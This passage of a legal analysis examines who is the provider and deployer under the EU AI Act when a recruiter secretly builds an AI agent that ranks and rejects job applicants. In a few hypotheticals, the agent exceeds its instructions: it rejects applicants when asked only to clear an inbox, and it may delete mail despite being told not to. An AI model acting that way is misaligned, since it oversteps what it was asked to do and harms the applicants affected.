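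However, the GDPR uses "under the authority of" to describe a person who is subordinate to an organisation, while the AI Act uses "under its authority" to describe how someone uses a system. The German versions use different wording, with the GDPR referring to a person who is "unterstellt" (subordinate) to the controller and the AI Act to use on one's own responsibility. The similar English wording is therefore weak evidence that the two laws mean the same thing.

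The principle in *Deutsche Wohnen* is more useful. The CJEU relied on competition cases going back to 1983 to show that management need not know about an infringement, so the principle is not specific to data protection. If the recruiter's acts on the firm's behalf count as the firm's acts, then her decision to deploy an agent could count as the firm's decision. That would answer the main objection to treating an employer that did not know about the agent as its deployer, which is that the employer never decided to use the system.

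But the court attributed infringements to a company that was already a controller. It did not hold that an employee's act could make a company a controller. The recruiter's firm becomes a controller by collecting applications, and the agent is only a new means of handling them. Under the AI Act, the firm has no comparable role until someone uses an AI system under its authority, and the parties would dispute whether that has happened.

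The court's concern in *juris* about people losing their protection applies equally to rejected applicants under the AI Act. But the ruling interprets a right to compensation under which the controller must prove that it was not responsible. The AI Act has no equivalent right against deployers, and no general duty like the one in Article 32(4) GDPR to keep staff within their instructions.

The AI Act is also built like a product-safety law, and many of its duties concern a particular system with a provider and instructions for use. A firm cannot follow the instructions for a system it doesn't know it has, but it can protect its mailbox without knowing which programs its staff might connect to it. It is therefore easier to justify holding a firm that doesn't know about a system to the GDPR's duties than to the AI Act's duties for deployers.

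The distinction between the firm's purposes and the employee's own purposes is easier to apply to deployers. The firm would be the deployer when the recruiter uses the agent to rank the firm's applicants, and the recruiter would be the deployer when she uses it for a private recruitment business. This distinction is sensible and a court could adopt it, but the court would have to explain why the purpose of the use matters more than the decision to deploy, which the European Commission emphasises.

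### Variants B, C and D

In variant B, where the manager knows about the agent and says nothing, the firm is the controller. It would be the controller even if she didn't know, but her silence makes it harder for the firm to argue that it took adequate precautions. There is also a strong case for treating the firm as the deployer, because it tolerated the agent and the agent was doing the firm's work.

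The firm is also the controller in variant C, despite its ban. The ban may help the firm resist a fine or compensation claim if the firm also trained its staff, restricted access to the mailbox and checked whether people complied. The data protection cases favour treating the firm as the deployer under the AI Act, but the Commission's definition of authority still points to the recruiter. The firm could therefore be the controller and the recruiter the deployer for the same rejection. An applicant seeking compensation would have a stronger case with a GDPR claim against the firm.

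In variant D, the firm remains the controller of the job applications even though the recruiter processes them on her own laptop and account. Unless the firm agreed to this, it may have to report a data breach, because she has sent applicants' data to a model company it may have no contract with. If she also keeps the applications to build her own candidate database, she becomes the controller for that use. Whether the firm is also the deployer depends little on its being the controller and mainly on whether it agreed to her use of the agent.

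## When assembling an agent makes someone its provider

The provider of a high-risk system has many more duties than its deployer. Before anyone uses the system, the provider must set up risk management, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. These duties suit a company that sells recruitment software, but the recruiter assembled her agent herself. She installed OpenClaw, connected a model, wrote the instructions and gave it access to the mailbox, so the provider's duties may be hers or her firm's.

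A person can become a provider in two ways. Article 3(3) covers anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name or trademark. Article 25(1) covers anyone who takes over the role from an existing provider, for example by giving a system a new, high-risk purpose.

### Who develops the agent

The Act doesn't define "develop". In a narrow sense, the model company and OpenClaw's contributors developed the agent, and the recruiter only chose some settings. In a wider sense, developing includes putting finished parts together. Article 3(68), in the text published by the European Commission, supports the wider sense. It describes a downstream provider as one that "integrates an AI model" into a system, even if another company supplies the model, so a provider need not have trained the model itself.

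There is also no complete AI system until someone joins the parts. An AI system must infer from its input how to generate outputs, and OpenClaw cannot do this without a model. Gardhouse and colleagues quote the Commission's preliminary view that an agent contains at least a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it usually has some form of interface. On this view, the model company supplies the model, the maintainers supply the interface and tools, and the recruiter completes the system by connecting them.

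But this could turn people who have made hardly any technical choices into developers. If pasting an API key into an email program counted as development, few people would be deployers only. A court could instead look at how much the person decided. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) argues that an agent's autonomy comes from its system prompts, its permissions, its sandboxing (the limits on where it can act) and the code that runs its loop. The recruiter wrote the instructions and set the permissions, while the maintainers wrote the code. Her choices are probably enough to make her a developer of an agent that ranks applicants. The case is weaker for someone who accepts every default and asks the agent for help with email.

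The firm meets this condition if it asked her to set up the agent, because it had an AI system developed. A firm that banned agents does not meet it, unless the law treats her work as the firm's own. OpenClaw's maintainers developed software, but they can argue that software without a model is not an AI system. A counterargument is that OpenClaw is of little use without a model, and its setup program looks for one to connect.

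The recruiter doesn't become the provider of the model itself, because she does no training. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts another company's general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute.

### Putting the agent into service under one's own name

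Placing a system on the market means first supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. The recruiter doesn't supply the agent to the market. The OpenClaw Foundation gives its software away and relies on donations, so it could argue that its activity isn't commercial. But the definition of putting into service doesn't mention commercial activity. If OpenClaw is an AI system, offering it for download might count as supplying it to deployers for first use.

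Article 3(11) also covers supply "for own use", so a person who assembles an agent and runs it herself can put it into service. If the recruiter is the deployer, she puts the agent into service when she first uses it. If the firm is the deployer and her acts count as the firm's, the firm puts the agent into service for its own use. If they don't, she could be supplying the agent to the firm, though this is an odd way to describe an employee doing her job.

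The system must also enter service "for its intended purpose", which Article 3(12) defines by the provider's instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation. The recruiter has written none of these, so the only statement of purpose is what she told the agent to do. A court would probably accept her instructions to the agent as sufficient, since otherwise people could avoid becoming providers by writing nothing down.

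The condition that the system carry the provider's "own name or trademark" is harder to meet. An agent that one employee uses at her desk may have no name, or may still be called OpenClaw. The firm's name appears on the rejection emails but not on the agent. Read literally, the condition would mean that neither the recruiter nor the firm is a provider. It would also exclude many companies that build systems for themselves, which would leave the words "own use" with little effect.

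*Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a publicly funded guide for German companies, doesn't seem to require a company to use its own name to count as a provider. It says a company is a provider if it builds an internal tool on an open model such as Llama and offers it to staff under the company's name, but also that a company is generally a provider if it simply runs a language model on its own servers for its employees. The guide has no legal force and doesn't explain the second example, but its approach fits the inclusion of own use better than the literal reading does.

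An employer that ordered the agent therefore fits Article 3(3)'s definition of a provider well, although it may not meet the condition about the name. A recruiter who acted alone fits the definition less well, and the maintainers can dispute almost every condition.

### Changing the purpose of an existing system

Article 25(1), on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, avoids some of these difficulties. A distributor, importer, deployer or "other third-party" becomes a provider by putting their name on a high-risk system, by substantially modifying one, or by changing the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The rule on changing the purpose, Article 25(1)(c), expressly covers general-purpose AI systems, which are built on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes. It can apply to someone who does no programming and puts no name on the product. It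 also covers third parties, so it can apply to the recruiter even if she is not the deployer.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE with support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, describes a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the chat system's purpose, even if the system itself is technically unchanged. The recruiter's agent does the same job and also sends the rejections.

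Schnurr is less certain about a company that licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its staff. Its HR employees still rank candidates themselves, but use the assistant to summarise CVs and sometimes to compare candidates' skills and degrees. It is unclear whether this is close enough to a high-risk purpose to make the company a provider. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers of high-risk systems, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk.

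The Act also recognises "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning predictable use outside the intended purpose, so using a system for something its provider didn't intend cannot always count as changing its purpose. One sensible distinction is between a single lapse and a lasting arrangement. A recruiter who once pastes two CVs into a chatbot has arguably misused it, while one who tells an agent to rank every application has given it a new purpose.

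Article 25(1)(c) applies only if the system is already on the market or in service. That condition is easy to show if the recruiter first used the agent for routine email and later told it to rank candidates. If she assembled it to rank candidates from the start, there may be no earlier system whose purpose she changed, and Article 3(3) fits better. It would be strange if her duties depended on which task she gave the agent first, so a court would have good reason to treat her as the provider under either provision.

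The rule is harder to apply when nobody chose the high-risk purpose. Suppose she tells the agent to clear her inbox, and it rejects the weaker applicants. Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to such cases, because the purpose emerges from the agent's behaviour rather than from a deliberate decision to deploy it. A regulator could argue that giving the agent such a broad instruction and access to job applications was itself a decision. But she never asked it to assess anyone, so it is hard to argue that she modified its intended purpose.

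The rule on substantial modification is more relevant to firms that buy recruitment software. In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a system assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it for internal promotions, adds performance reviews and attendance data, and has it analyse video recordings. These changes probably count as a substantial modification if they weren't foreseen in the original assessment. It is less clear whether only lowering the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings would also count.

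This test compares the changed system with the one the provider assessed. A self-assembled agent normally has no such assessment, and its user can replace the model or add a skill at any time. Even an assessed agent may behave differently as it builds up memory or finds new ways to combine its tools. Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers cannot currently place a high-risk agent on the EU market if they cannot trace such changes.

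### Which recruitment tasks are high-risk

Nannini and colleagues count agents that screen CVs, rank candidates and draft rejections as high-risk under Annex III of the Act, whatever their provider calls the technology. They say an agent that drafts replies and schedules meetings falls under Article 50's transparency rules and data protection law instead.

An agent that only sorts job applications by vacancy may also be exempt. According to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the Commission's draft guidelines exempt systems that do purely preparatory work, such as classifying documents, without assessing the specific case. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them. Ranking candidates by suitability almost certainly does this, and a summary that describes some applicants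 as stronger than others may too.

The recruiter probably couldn't avoid the high-risk rules by splitting the work among several agents or skills. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* reports that the draft also covers agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

### When a general-purpose system is already high-risk

A general-purpose system may be high-risk before the recruiter changes anything. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude those uses. This applies especially where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's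 examples or marketing promote the uses it excludes.

Before the draft appeared, Nannini and colleagues also considered a general disclaimer insufficient if an agent platform's tools make high-risk uses technically trivial. They advise providers of such platforms either to exclude these uses through both contracts and technical measures, or to design for the strictest rules that could foreseeably apply.

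Oddly, the draft would make the recruiter's position depend on the vendor's manuals and marketing, which she may never have read. Article 25(1)(c) covers only systems that have "not been classified as high-risk". If a vendor's general-purpose agent is high-risk from the start, she doesn't make it high-risk by ranking applicants with it, and the vendor remains the provider. But if the vendor has clearly and consistently excluded recruitment, she changes the agent's purpose and can become the provider. It is unclear what happens if the vendor should have classified the system as high-risk but didn't.

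If OpenClaw counts as an AI system, the same reasoning applies to its maintainers. Unless their materials consistently exclude high-risk uses, the foundation could become the provider of a high-risk system that it gives away for free. The maintainers could exclude these uses in the documentation, but the MIT licence doesn't restrict what people use the software for, and users could remove any technical block the maintainers added to the code.

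The draft is not binding and may still change. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* reports that the consultation closed on 23 July 2026 and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission doesn't appear to have published one by early December. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*, the Commission must also issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. In the May draft, the Commission said it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, but these don't appear to be out either.

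### What the original provider still has to do

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, amended Article 25(2) in July 2026. When someone else becomes the provider under Article 25(1), the initial provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must help the new provider comply. The initial provider must share enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing. It has none of these duties if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

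This exemption protects a vendor from having to assist customers who do something the vendor's terms prohibit.

But for general-purpose systems, the exemption may remove most of the duty to help people who change a system's purpose. Under the Commission's draft, a provider keeps such a system out of the high-risk category by consistently limiting its use or excluding high-risk uses. A provider that has done this will often qualify for the exemption too, so a recruiter who ignored a clear exclusion could become the provider without any right to the vendor's help. If the provider hasn't done this, the system is already high-risk, and a customer who uses it for recruitment doesn't take over the provider's role. The duty would therefore mainly help people who repurpose narrower products, such as a tool for sorting customer complaints whose maker said nothing about other uses.

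### What the open-source provisions leave in scope

The open-source exemption in Article 2(12) may protect OpenClaw's maintainers for the software they release, provided they don't offer it for high-risk uses and it falls outside the bans and transparency rules. It doesn't protect the recruiter once she puts her agent into service to rank applicants. Her agent may also include a proprietary model, so it is doubtful that the whole system is open source.

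The bans also apply to open-source providers, but the lawmakers recognised that these providers have less control over their software. The 2026 amendments ban AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council write that providers should correct misuse where reasonable, taking into account how they distribute the system, including as open source.

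Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Those who make tools, services or components publicly available under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if their models are open.

OpenClaw's maintainers and the developers of open-source skills therefore don't need an agreement with the recruiter. The model company does need one, and Membrane, the company behind one of the Gmail skills, might too if its hosted service isn't open source. A recruiter with an ordinary subscription has little chance of negotiating such agreements. The European Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, but the supplier would still have to accept them.

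The maintainers can therefore write most of an agent's code without having a provider's or supplier's duties under the Act. Product liability law separately determines whether they could be liable for defects.

### Whether the two roles collapse

Osmond and Jego argue that the distinction between provider and deployer "collapses" in agents built from several parts. In their example, a deployer takes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, wraps it in an execution loop and gives it access to a live database. They think this fundamentally alters the system and that the Act's definitions give no clear way to attribute liability for its behaviour.

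Osmond and Jego's criticism goes too far as a description of the law. Nannini and colleagues point out that one person can be both provider and deployer, and Article 25 has rules for when a deployer becomes a provider. The rules are uncertain, but the roles remain distinct. The criticism is stronger when applied to the reason for having two roles. The Act relies on the provider to test the system and explain its limits to the deployer. If the recruiter is both, she has to write the instructions for herself, and becoming the provider gives her no extra expertise.

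Gardhouse and colleagues consider the lack of information the greater problem. They credit the Act with recognising that several parties share responsibility, but argue that those further down the chain may lack timely, detailed information and the technical means to monitor or override an agent. They also point out that the makers of an agent's tools are often neither model nor system providers, so the Act relies mainly on contracts to get information from them.

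This is a convincing account of a software company that builds agents on a hosted model, which could use better documentation and technical access. But OpenClaw's code is already public, and the recruiter probably couldn't assess it. More documents from the model company would not enable her to test the software.

Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start by listing all the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Providers should ask whether each tool processes personal data, works with a connected product, publishes or moderates content on a platform, or operates in a regulated sector. They also advise each company that contributes a model, framework or configuration to check whether it has become a provider itself.

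Their approach explains why the same installation can be low-risk for one of the recruiter's tasks and high-risk for the other. But an agent that can run any command on her computer can take too many actions to list. Nannini and colleagues would impose technical restrictions on it. For example, an agent that summarises email should have read-only access to the mailbox, because a model may not follow an instruction not to delete anything. A firm's IT department could set up these restrictions for an agent it knew about, but an employee acting alone would first have to realise that she might be a provider.

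### The provider in the recruiter's two tasks

Under Article 3(3), the recruiter or the firm could be the provider of an agent that only drafts routine emails, depending on who had it set up. It makes little difference who the provider is, because the agent isn't high-risk and needs no conformity assessment. If the agent also communicates with people directly, the provider may have to make sure they know they are dealing with AI.

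If the agent ranks applicants and rejects the lowest-ranked, the consequences are much greater. The table assumes that no vendor is already the provider of a high-risk system.

| Variant | Likely provider when the agent ranks applicants |
|---|---|
| A: the firm approved the agent | The firm, if it approved ranking; otherwise probably the recruiter |
| B: her manager knows and says nothing | The firm, if the manager knew about the ranking and her silence counts as the firm's |
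| C: a written policy bans such tools | The recruiter, unless her acts count as the firm's |
| D: her own laptop and account, with work data | The firm if it agreed to the ranking, otherwise probably the recruiter |
| E: she is a freelancer | The freelancer, unless the firm had the agent set up for its own use |

Under the Commission's guidance, employees who follow instructions are not separate deployers. The guidance doesn't mention providers, but the same approach would make sense in variant A, since a recruiter who sets up a ranking agent on the firm's orders is building it for the firm. Variant C is less certain because the recruiter changed the agent's purpose against the firm's orders. A court could still treat the firm as the provider if it attributes employees' acts to companies, as the CJEU did with data protection fines.

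The high-risk rules for recruitment start on 2 December 2027. According to the European Commission's draft, systems already in service before a cut-off date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. An agent whose user keeps changing its model and skills could easily meet that condition. If a recruiter counted as the agent's provider, she would then need a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for it. Her only realistic way to comply would be to stop using it to rank applicants.

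## What a deployer must do, and whether an unknowing employer can do it

If the recruiter's firm is the deployer of an agent it has never heard of, the firm has a deployer's duties for that agent. It can still perform some of them, for example by training its staff, but others, such as supervising the agent, require it to know that the agent is running.

The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties, softened the duty on AI literacy and added two bans. The table uses the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Annex III lists the Act's high-risk uses, including recruitment.

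| Duty | What the deployer must do | Applies from | What it must already know |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Take measures to support the AI skills and knowledge of staff and others who use AI on its behalf | 2 February 2025; softer wording since 27 July 2026 | Roughly what AI its staff use, and for what |
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Avoid the banned uses | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the two new bans | Nothing, although it cannot be sure of complying without knowing what staff do |
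| Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation (Article 50(3)) | Tell the people exposed to the system | 2 August 2026 | That such a system is running |
| Deep fakes and certain published text (Article 50(4)) | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | 2 August 2026 | Where the content came from, unless a person reviews the text |
| High-risk systems (Article 26) | Follow the instructions, assign oversight, monitor, keep logs, inform people and report incidents | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses | The system, its provider and its task |
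| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Assess the effects before first use; mainly for public bodies and private firms that provide public services | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses | The planned use, before it begins |

### Training staff to use tools the employer hasn't found

Until July 2026, Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lewis Silkin (2026) concludes that the law requires no specific outcome. The firm expects companies to document their training but not to certify each person's competence.

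The duty extends to ordinary chatbots. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers written before the amendment, says that a company whose employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text must comply with Article 4. It also says the company should inform those employees of specific risks, such as hallucination, where a model makes things up. The answer doesn't depend on who chose ChatGPT or whether the company approved it. This fits the view that an employer is the deployer whenever its employees use AI for work, but the Commission may have been thinking only of tools the employer permits.

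The Commission also lists the minimum questions a literacy programme should cover. AESIA's *Article 4*, a page from Spain's AI supervisor, reproduces the list, which includes "What AI is used in our organisation?" A firm that doesn't know about its employees' agents will answer this incorrectly. Its training can still teach recruiters that an agent with access to a mailbox can send messages by itself, that ranking applicants is a high-risk use, and whom to ask before installing anything. The recruiter might learn from such a course that her undisclosed agent is a legal problem.

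The duty also covers contractors and others outside the staff who use AI on the deployer's behalf. A firm that directs a freelancer's use of an agent, as it might in variant E, should therefore include her.

Article 4 binds only providers and deployers, so a firm that uses no AI has no duty to train anyone. Few firms of 200 people are likely to use no AI. A firm that knowingly deploys even one AI system needs a literacy programme, and can easily add a warning about agents to it.

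### Banned uses and published content

A firm complies with Article 5 as long as nobody uses AI on its behalf in ways the article bans. It can forbid such uses and restrict access to sensitive material, such as recordings of video calls. But the text of Article 5 makes no exception for firms that take precautions. If the firm is responsible for the recruiter's use, and her agent infers her colleagues' emotions from their calls, the firm's ignorance doesn't make the use lawful.

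The two bans added in 2026, on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, are narrower in this respect. A deployer breaks them only by using a system "for the purpose of generating or manipulating" such material. It would be hard to attribute that purpose to a firm whose employee did this in secret.

*Deployer obligations under the AI Act* (Angene, 2026) points out that the labelling rule in Article 50(4) is the more relevant duty for most employers. The rule covers deep fakes and text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission doesn't regard professional correspondence between individuals or internal company communications as published. The recruiter's rejections and her emails to suppliers therefore need no label under this rule.

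Suppose she also has the agent write an article about the local job market for the firm's website. The firm must label the article as AI-generated unless a person has reviewed its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Correcting the spelling is not enough. A firm whose editor checks the facts in everything it publishes can meet this duty without knowing who used an agent. However, the exception no longer applies if someone uses AI to rewrite the text after the editor approves it.

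There is no such exception for deep fakes. If the agent generates a realistic photograph of a smiling team for a job advertisement, the firm will probably have to disclose this, because the European Commission counts depictions of people who could plausibly exist as deep fakes. Approval from an editor who doesn't realise that AI made the picture doesn't satisfy this requirement. Providers must mark generated images in a machine-readable way, so the firm could check its pictures for these marks, but an image from an agent that an employee assembled herself may not have one.

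### Disclosure by the agent itself

The European Commission states in its guidelines that agents that can interact with people must disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. A provider that cannot tell in advance whether its agent will contact people should design the agent to disclose itself whenever contact is reasonably likely.

This duty comes from Article 50(1), which binds the provider, not the deployer. The article requires only that people know they are dealing with AI. The Commission's non-binding guidelines add the part about whom the agent acts for. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only once the Commission had formally adopted them in all languages. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of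 AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated in November, describes them as adopted and offers translations.

It is unclear whom the recruiter's agent should name. In variant C, it writes from the firm's mailbox about the firm's vacancy, so an applicant would expect it to name the firm. But the firm has banned agents and could object that nothing acts on its behalf without its permission. Choosing whom to name in the first line of the email would therefore raise much the same question that lawyers dispute about who the deployer is.

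It is also unclear who has to build in the disclosure. The Commission exempts providers of open-source components that aren't AI systems, and OpenClaw's maintainers may be among them. The duty could then fall on whoever assembled the agent. The recruiter could easily tell the agent to say it is an AI. But an applicant's reply might then alert the firm, which gives her good reason not to if she is hiding the agent from her manager.

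She can avoid the question by reading each draft properly and sending it herself. The Commission doesn't require disclosure when people review AI-written messages and remain the main correspondents.

### High-risk duties that need a known system

Article 26 contains most of the duties for deployers of high-risk systems. The European Commission announces further guidance on these duties in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), so for now readers have to rely largely on the article's text.

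The deployer must assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In variant C, the recruiter may watch her agent closely, but the firm has not assigned anyone to do so. It hasn't checked whether she understands how the agent ranks people, or given her time to review the results. The softer wording of Article 4 doesn't remove the firm's duty, because Article 26 still requires the person overseeing the agent to be trained.

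The deployer must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. A firm that doesn't know about the agent can't tell the applicants. It could state in every job advertisement that AI may be used in selection, but a firm that had banned agents would be unlikely to write this, and applicants still couldn't learn from the notice whether an agent had ranked them.

Employers must also inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before they use a high-risk system at the workplace. This matters for the recruiter's agent mainly if it ranks colleagues who apply for internal vacancies. The duty covers only "deployers who are employers", so if the recruiter is the sole deployer, nobody owes her colleagues this notice.

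A deployer must keep the logs that the system generates automatically for at least six months, but only to the extent that it controls them, so the rule takes some account of what a deployer can do. If the agent runs on a work computer, the firm arguably controls the logs without knowing they exist. A general backup policy might preserve them, while wiping the computer for a colleague to use might destroy them. In variant D, any logs on the recruiter's own laptop are probably outside the firm's control. Excusing the firm from keeping those logs is fair to it, but an applicant may lose the best evidence of why the agent rejected her.

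Similarly, a deployer must ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, but only as far as it controls that data. The firm controls the applications mailbox, so it controls much of what the agent reads, but it has no reason to examine the applications as input for an AI system.

A deployer must report a serious incident only once it has identified one. Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so an agent that systematically ranks women lower could cause one. A firm that doesn't know about the agent hasn't identified any incident, so it probably hasn't broken this duty. But if the firm counts as the deployer, it breaks the duty to assign oversight the first time the agent ranks someone without that oversight, even if it doesn't know about the agent.

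Once the firm discovers a serious incident, it must inform the provider first and then the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. If the recruiter became the provider by assembling the agent, the firm would have to report the incident to its own employee before telling the authority.

Article 27 probably doesn't apply to the recruiter's firm, unless the firm provides public services. If she worked for a town council, the council would have to assess the agent's effects on fundamental rights before its first use and notify the authority of the results. The assessment must describe how long and how often the council intends to use it, who is likely to be affected and how people will supervise the agent. The council can't do any of this in time if it discovers the agent six months later.

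### When there are no instructions to follow

Even a firm that knows about the agent may be unable to perform some of these duties, because they depend on information that the provider is supposed to supply. Article 26 requires deployers to follow a system's instructions for use and to monitor the system on the basis of those instructions. The European Commission adds that the instructions should describe the oversight measures the deployer has to take.

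OpenClaw's maintainers can't supply all the information a deployer needs, because they don't know how well one recruiter's combination of model, skills and instructions will rank candidates, or which mistakes her manager should look for. A firm that approves the agent in variant A therefore lacks these details too. If the firm is also the provider, it must write the instructions for use. If the recruiter is the provider, the firm depends on an employee who may not realise she has to write any.

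Article 26 has no rule for a deployer that never received instructions. It does bar public authorities, but not private firms, from using a high-risk system that they find is missing from the EU's database. A private firm without instructions would still be wise to stop using the agent for ranking, since it could hardly show proper use.

### What general measures can achieve

Besides restricting access to the mailbox, an employer can reduce the risk from unknown agents by requiring a named person to decide on each rejection and record the reason. A second recruiter who reads the original applications before the rejections go out would catch some of the agent's mistakes, even if she didn't know an agent was involved. She would catch fewer if she read only a summary and didn't know a model had written it, because she would have no particular reason to suspect an invented qualification in it.

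These precautions are sensible, but they don't fulfil a deployer's duties under Article 26. Requiring a person to approve rejections doesn't assign anyone to oversee a particular system, and blocking most programs from the mailbox doesn't preserve the logs of the one that gained access.

Article 26 supports a reasonable argument that an unknowing firm cannot be the deployer, because legislators would not have given it duties it cannot perform. The argument is weaker for the definition as a whole, because the same definition applies to Articles 4 and 50(4), and a firm can do much of what those require through training and editorial checks.

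Making the recruiter the deployer solves only part of the problem. She knows what the agent does, can switch it off and can keep its logs. But she has no staff to train, and she can assign oversight only to herself. She would also have to tell applicants about an agent that she may be hiding from her employer. Article 26 is written for a deployer that knows the system and has an organisation to manage it, but in variant C the knowledge and the organisation are split between the recruiter and the firm.

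### The recruiter's two tasks

The table applies the duties to both of the recruiter's tasks, on the assumption that the firm is the deployer.

| Duty | Drafting routine emails | Ranking and rejecting applicants | Can the firm comply without knowing about the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Applies | Applies, and calls for more training | Largely, through general training |
| Article 5 | Unlikely to matter | Matters if, for example, the agent infers race from applicants' photographs | Only if nobody uses AI in a banned way |
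| Article 50(3) | Unlikely to matter | Matters only if the agent recognises emotions or categorises people biometrically | No |
| Article 50(4) | No label on correspondence | No label on rejections | For text, through editorial review; for deep fakes, only if someone spots them |
| Article 26 | Doesn't apply | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Mostly not |
| Article 27 | Doesn't apply | Applies from 2 December 2027 if the firm provides public services | No |

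If the agent only drafts emails, the deployer has to do little more than support staff training. Legislators intended such light duties for ordinary software. When the European Commission prepared its proposal for the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. The provider has more to do, since Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable form, with an exception for standard editing help, and to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

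The deployer's duties are much heavier when the agent ranks applicants, and it matters a great deal whether they fall on the firm or the recruiter. To know whether Article 26 applies, the firm also has to know what she asks the agent to do, not just which programs its staff have installed. An inventory that correctly lists her agent as an email assistant could be wrong a day later, after she asks it to rank new applications.

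Until 2 December 2027, however, the deployer of a ranking agent has almost the same duties under the AI Act as the deployer of an email assistant. The Act's rules on oversight, logs and notice to applicants do not apply until that date, although data protection law already applies to the rejections.

Agents already in service by then may be exempt from those rules unless their design changes significantly, although Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. To use this exemption, a private firm would need to know when the recruiter first used the agent to rank applicants and what she has changed since. A firm that learns about the agent only in 2028 may have to rely on her account of both.

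## Who the deployer is under US state laws

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU AI Act. If the recruiter's firm were American, its duties would depend on its state and sometimes on its city. Colorado, Connecticut and Texas place duties on deployers. Most other laws relevant to hiring apply to the employer or the business instead, which leaves less room for dispute over whom the law covers when an employee installs an agent without permission.

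### What is in force in December 2026

Colorado passed the best-known state law on deployers, Senate Bill 24-205, in 2024, but it never took effect. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Colorado delayed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, and Attorney General Phil Weiser then said he would not enforce it that summer, following a federal lawsuit. Elon Musk's company xAI had filed the suit in April. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a law replacing Senate Bill 24-205.

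The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), mainly through notices, records and a right to ask for human review. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended, but this seems to concern the 2024 law, which xAI challenged. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page gives 1 January 2027 for the new law and mentions no suspension. The lawsuit is probably a smaller threat to the new law than it was to the old one, because xAI objected particularly to the duty to prevent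 "algorithmic discrimination", and CFO Dive reports that the new law drops all references to algorithmic discrimination.

Connecticut followed with Public Act 26-15, which its governor signed on 27 May 2026, according to *Connecticut's New AI Law Mandates Disclosure of Automated Employment-Related Decision Technology* (Evans, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026). Most of the Act took effect on 1 October 2026, but Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the rules on automated employment decisions cover only systems deployed on or after 1 October 2027.

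Several older rules already apply to hiring. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. California's civil rights regulations on automated decision systems took effect in October 2025. Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act and Illinois's HB 3773 took effect on 1 January 2026. AI Law Tracker lists HB 3773 as an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act. California's privacy rules on automated decision-making technology start on the same day as Colorado's law.

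### How the definitions compare

| Law | Who has the duties | What the law covers |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | A deployer: "a person doing business in Colorado that deploys a covered ADMT" | Technology whose output "materially influences" a decision about, for example, employment |
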